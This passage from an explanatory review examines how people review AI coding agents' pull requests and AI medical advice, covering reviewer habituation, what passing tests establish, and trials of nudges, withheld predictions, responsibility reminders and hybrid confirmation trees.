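Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the number of comments fell by 22%. Comparing each reviewer's earlier half with their later half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it does not pick out the two extremes. In that comparison, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% did not change.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so reviewers may not have spent longer reading.

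Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers inspect less closely after many uneventful reviews. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to have a larger drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that if reviewers had simply learned that the agents were reliable, they would have approved more but kept inspecting as deeply.

The number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers inspect code, since they often comment on a line because they have found something wrong with it. If the code improved, an equally careful reviewer would find fewer problems, write fewer comments and approve more often. The fall in comments is therefore consistent with either better code or less careful review.

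### Did the reviewers change, or did the code?

Reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% to 41.7% by July. But improvements in the agents could also explain why only their approval rate rose, and the companies behind all four main agents updated them during 2025.

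Agents' pull requests stayed almost the same size, so smaller changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. The code could still have been better written in July than in January.

The strongest evidence that better agents don't explain the rise in approval comes from a statistical model that Yu and colleagues fitted to each reviewer's decisions. If better agents were the explanation, approval should have depended mostly on the date of the review. The model showed that approval was associated with the number of reviews the person had done, and hardly at all with the date. However, a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for telling the two effects apart.

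The results for individual agents also don't show whether reviewers became more approving or the agents improved. Approval rose clearly only for GitHub Copilot, by 9.1 points. People who reviewed several agents seemed to become more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers changed. But the numbers were small, and the agents may all have improved at once.

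Reviewers may also have become better at working with agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that people involved in these reviews often steer the agent instead of independently examining its code. Someone who has steered 50 pull requests may have learned to give clearer instructions and so get better code. Approval rates would then rise with experience only for agents' code, even if reviewers were as careful as before.

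A simpler explanation is also possible, because the approval rate counts reviews, and one pull request can receive several. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, its approval rate is one in three. If the reviewer comments only once on the next one before approving it, the rate is one in two, even though the reviewer approved both.

The study is therefore good evidence that reviews of agents' code changed as reviewers gained experience, but weak evidence that reviewers became careless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality and that rising approval would be rational if agents had improved. Finding out would require grading the approved code from early and late reviews. If habituation were the main cause, a larger share of the code approved in late reviews should have serious errors.

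Studies of what happens to code after approval come closest to comparing a reviewer's early approvals with later ones, but they compare agents' code with people's. *Will It Survive?* (2026) summarises research in which later developers replaced agents' code about as often as human code but made more corrections to it. It also cites a study in which agents' pull requests were more often followed by a fix within 30 days. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that such results depend on how researchers count. One method counts a line as gone after any change to it, with no explanation of how it handles renamed files or changes in spacing. A line can also remain for years because nobody uses that part of the program.

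### What an approval record leaves out

The word "approved" can describe very different reviews. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where an engineer described having an AI agent read a pull request, checking the agent's findings, and then making a decision. GitHub recorded only the approval. An engineer who works this way may miss whatever the agent missed. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure, and the system counted both as ordinary approvals.

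*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests spend less time in review and attract fewer comments, even per line changed. In many cases, the only person involved is the one who set the agent to work. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If the agent counts as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has sharply declined.

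Not all the evidence suggests that AI code gets lighter review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI code than human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code was worse.

Rejection is just as hard to interpret as a sign of whether code is correct. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that, among four of the agents it covers, the share of pull requests that projects merged ranged from 43% for Copilot to 65% for Cursor. These figures can't be used to rank the agents by correctness, because people use the agents for different work and merge rates vary by type of work. Projects merged 88% of Claude Code's changes to build systems but only half of its changes to tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research which found that only 35.7%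 of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A team may reject working code because it no longer wants the feature or has already fixed the problem another way.

### What passing tests establish

Tests give reviewers firmer evidence than their impression of the code. A passing test shows that the code produced the expected result for that input, under those conditions. It is stronger evidence about the rest of the code when fewer incorrect changes would also pass.

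Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 60 are right, and 57 of those pass the tests. If 12 of the 40 wrong changes also pass, a change that passes has a 57/69 = 83% chance of being right. If better tests let through only four of the wrong changes and the same 57 right ones, the chance rises to 57/61 = 93%.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways a wrong code change can pass a project's tests. The tests may never run the affected code, or they may run it but check too little of the result. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A proposed fix changed how one function handles special characters, and the tests confirmed that function's output. Another function, which processes web addresses, also needed a change, but no test covered the connection between the two, so the incomplete fix passed.

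Both examples come from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects that researchers use to test coding agents. An agent solves a problem if its change passes the project's tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 changes that had passed. When the auditors ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, 68 of the changes failed. When they generated new tests to compare each change with the developers' fix, 260 behaved differently.

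A problem can have several good solutions, so different behaviour isn't always wrong. The auditors examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. If those 77 were typical, between 74 and 246 of the 260 were incorrect, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were too. Experts often could not tell what the program was supposed to do, even with the developers' fix to compare against.

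Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) proposes detecting this by loosening the suspect requirement, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether changes that had failed now pass. Because looser tests always let more code through, the researchers also loosen tests they have no reason to suspect, for comparison.

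A test result can also depend partly on luck. At the financial startup, the engineer found a test that had passed in the project's automated checks but failed in three of five runs on a local computer. A reviewer who saw only the pass would have had no reason to run the test again.

Maintainers, who decide which changes join a project, may reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests for SWE-bench problems without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

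Some of those changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so the result does not mean that half were incorrect. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt, so they could not respond to a reviewer as a human developer would. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks and had to judge mainly by reading.

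## What helps people reject wrong advice and keep right advice?

Some measures against overreliance make people accept less advice, both right and wrong. Suppose an AI tool gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. A new warning lowers acceptance of the wrong ones by 20 percentage points and of the right ones by five. People have become more selective, but the warning prevents two errors and causes 4.5 new ones. With the same effects, it would prevent more errors than it causes only if the AI were wrong more than 20% of the time. If people also spend an extra minute on each recommendation, the warning adds 100 minutes of work.

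A useful trial of any measure to help people judge AI advice reports how often they rejected wrong advice, how often they kept right advice and how long the work took, but few trials report all three.

| Measure | Intended effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | The person has an initial judgement to compare with the advice | People keep their first answer even when the AI is right |
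| Making advice easier to check | Checking becomes worth the effort | The easy check misses the error that matters |
| Warnings and nudges | People look harder at doubtful advice | People doubt all advice equally |
| Withholding doubtful advice | People never see likely errors | People read a meaning into the gap |
| Assigning responsibility | People check what they must answer for | Blame makes people cautious but no better at finding errors |

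### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

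The best-known test with AI advice dates from 2021, before people commonly used LLMs at work. In that experiment, with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing functions reduced overreliance but explanations did not, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Some overreliance remained, and people tended to find the most effective forcing functions the most frustrating. They may also have rejected more right advice, so the drop in overreliance doesn't show that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

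*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forcing function can improve the average result in an experiment, but experienced reviewers can learn to type meaningless text into a text box to satisfy it. It recommends adding such steps only where they matter most, for example when a code change is large or has little test evidence. A team that adds a step without extending the deadline may leave reviewers with less time for the most serious cases.

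*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors do better if they see the AI's analysis before or after making their own. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one order or the other and gave them an hour for up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4, now an old model, instructed to compare the doctor's analysis with its own and criticise each diagnosis. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

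| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before seeing the AI's | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI than unaided, whether they saw it first or later. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 points higher than those who saw it later (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, though this too could be chance.

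These results don't show that deciding first is a mistake. The AI scored higher than unaided physicians, so any order that led physicians to follow it more would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not vary whether the advice was right, so they could not measure which order helped physicians reject wrong advice. Among physicians who decided first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

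In the trial, the physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI's answers then resembled theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not always prevent this. A doctor who wants a second opinion should therefore write down her diagnosis but not show it to the AI until it has answered.

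### Making advice easier to check

People sometimes accept AI advice unchecked because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only if it lets the person check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that users defer more as answers become harder to confirm.

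For the developer whose tool was wrong 1% of the time, checking an answer saved an average of 2.4 minutes of repairs. If better checking software cut each check from five minutes to one, checking every answer would be worthwhile, and he would notice much sooner if the error rate rose.

Unlike a general warning, a good check gives different results for right and wrong answers, so it can reduce acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. But a quick check helps only if it tests for the kind of error the advice contains. At the online shop, an automated test that entered database code instead of a name could have found the flaw in the time the developer's two trial runs took.

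The form of an explanation may affect how easy it is to check. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study in which Spitzer and colleagues varied how an LLM presented its advice to radiologists. Radiologists made the best diagnoses and relied on the advice more appropriately when it came with step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it came as a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diseases that doctors routinely use. This may be because a radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, while a list gives her less to check.

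Marking suspicious parts of an answer can also make checking easier, if the marks are in the right places. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which marking likely errors in code drew programmers' attention to them. But in one study, highlighting words that the model had given a low probability did not change programmers' behaviour. Such probabilities can be a poor guide to errors, because a model may give two equally good variable names similar, fairly low probabilities and give a high probability to code that contains a security flaw.

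### Measures for reviewing code

The clearest software evidence for the verification-cost account comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

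Developers expect authorship to affect how they review code. In a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents also reported relying less on test coverage for AI code and more on working through critical cases themselves. These answers may reflect how people would like to review code more than how they actually do. But a label may also matter more at work, where reviewers know something about the author, than it did in the experiment.

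Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. In one that Rahman and colleagues cite, 28 students had to check and repair code. Those who knew that an LLM had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested explanations with 34 participants. An LLM recommended accepting or rejecting real code changes, and participants saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with comments and explanations of particular lines. They trusted the version with explanations most (3.99 out of 5), but agreed most often with the version that had only comments (89%). The time they took did not differ reliably between versions. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may have prompted people to question the advice. That would help if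 the advice they questioned was wrong, but the study did not measure responses to right and wrong recommendations separately.

A simpler approach is to encourage developers to look at alternatives to the first suggestion. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites work by Oertel and colleagues in which this improved the code developers adopted without harming productivity. Better code on average is good evidence for this approach, but it doesn't show how often developers passed over a correct first suggestion.

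None of these software studies shows that a tool or routine makes developers reject more wrong code while still accepting as much correct code. Singh and colleagues came closest because they measured acceptance of both, but they tested the effect of complexity, not a way to reduce it.

### Warnings about particular answers

A warning that varies from answer to answer is more promising than a general notice. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for every case. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors.

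Physicians in half of the trial received a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. They saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three LLMs from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

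Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped when half of the advice was wrong. But the published result averages all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge also made physicians doubt correct advice.

The trial's result could have come from different effects on correct and wrong recommendations. The nudge may have raised scores by about 15 points on the three wrong recommendations and had no effect on the three correct ones, or it may have raised scores by about 20 points on the wrong ones and lowered them by five on the correct ones. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.5.

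The traffic light may also work less well on naturally occurring errors. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, which may have made them easier for the models to recognise. LLMs also share many errors, so all three could be confident in the same wrong recommendation. Physicians received the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

### Withholding doubtful advice

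A system that can identify advice that is probably wrong could hide it instead of attaching a warning. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that people who receive no advice decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

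Each clinician assessed nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them, and each disease has its own treatment. Clinicians worked alone on three cases and then with AI predictions on six. Three of those six cases included at least one doubtful prediction. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones.

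The table covers treatment decisions about diseases for which the prediction was doubtful, nearly always because it was wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding the predictions removed the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones, which remained more common than when clinicians worked without AI. For these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving one unnecessarily. The 95% intervals for the individual percentages are wide (40% to 69% for right decisions with predictions withheld), and the gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance.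 After collecting the data, Jabbour and colleagues also found a problem with how the survey had selected some of the cases.

A clinician who sees that the AI predicts heart failure is likely but gives no prediction for pneumonia may assume pneumonia is unlikely. Participants had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean this, but that may not have been enough. Or the diseases with predictions may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed largely unaffected. Their rate of missed treatments was only two percentage points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points higher for the others. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

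The researchers in this experiment knew the right answers, which a filter in real use would not. They withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were right. Suppose an ordinary filter checked 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right, and hid eight of the ten wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Users would lose nine pieces of right advice to avoid eight wrong ones.

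Jiang and colleagues propose using their prediction of whether a developer will accept a code suggestion to hide those the developer would probably reject. This could spare developers some interruptions, but it would select suggestions by their chance of acceptance rather than their correctness, so a developer who habitually accepts unsafe database code would still see it.

### Assigning responsibility

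People might check advice more carefully if they know they will have to answer for the result. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an online experiment published in July 2026. They analysed results from 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. For each of ten written cases, physicians made an initial diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

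The groups received different statements about how physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. Under Liu and Wu's "dynamic structure", a reminder of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No responsibility statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
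| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible had no clear effect on accuracy. Reminding them of that responsibility when they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement about responsibility (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Sharing responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy by 9.6 points, but that could be chance (95% interval −19.9 to 0.7).

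Liu and Wu do not report separate results for right and wrong advice, but reminders may have helped physicians choose which advice to follow. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Those who received reminders ended up with far more right answers, although initial accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Knowing how often GPT-5.2 was right might help explain why the equal-responsibility group changed more diagnoses than the control group but got fewer right.

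The very small gap of 0.040 is probably between each physician's average confidence and average accuracy, because physicians who got 28% of cases wrong could hardly have been so well calibrated on every case. If so, the physicians knew roughly how many diagnoses they had got right, but not necessarily which ones.

The accuracy result is fairly clear for a small experiment, but the reason for it is unclear. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible physicians felt, and mistakes had no real consequences. They also warn that reminders could lose their effect over time, as other medical alerts do.

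In software, responsibility may help because, if a named developer understands a change, the reviewer can ask them why it works, which is often quicker than working it out from the code. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

### Combining judgements without showing the advice

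All these measures leave one person to decide what to do with the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, makes the final decision.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The tree reaches the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

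(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826

So the tree would be right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI. In reality, people and AIs often find the same cases difficult, which reduces the benefit.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets came from medicine (two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy), and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers combined the AI's answers with those of people who worked without advice, then compared the results with the decisions of people who saw the advice.

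The tree was more accurate in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled improvement of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so were poor at breaking ties.

The improvement came entirely from cases where the AI was right, in which the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than they were. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The next table covers only the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

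| | Person who saw the advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

The percentages in each column are equivalent to RAIR and RSR. They add up to 114% for people with advice and 118% for the tree, so the tree was hardly better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones. It mainly gave the AI's answers more weight, which helped because they were usually right.

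By a rough calculation from the same averages, in every 100 cases the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and the person in about 13. People with advice would get 17.5 of these 34 cases right. The tree would get 21, the same as always accepting the AI's answer, although results differed between the ten sets. With the tree, however, a person has independently reached every final answer, which matters where the law or the public expects a person to be accountable.

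This method takes up a second person's time. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could save specialists' time by having junior doctors make the first judgement and asking a specialist only about disagreements. People of every skill level gained most when the second person was a strong performer. However, the researchers reconstructed these results from old decisions. A real specialist would know that every case she received was disputed, and might judge it differently.

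Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of older experiments used a harder standard, comparing people who had AI help with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it but fell short of this standard. Everett and colleagues' physicians fit that pattern, since neither order of working brought their average score above the AI's. A measure can therefore improve on ordinary AI advice, as the tree does, without making people more accurate than the AI alone.

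The tree also works only for questions with few possible answers, and every decision in the ten sets was between two options. A second doctor who had to choose between the family doctor's diagnosis of asthma and the AI tool's diagnosis of anaemia from heavy periods could not have found the bowel tumour.
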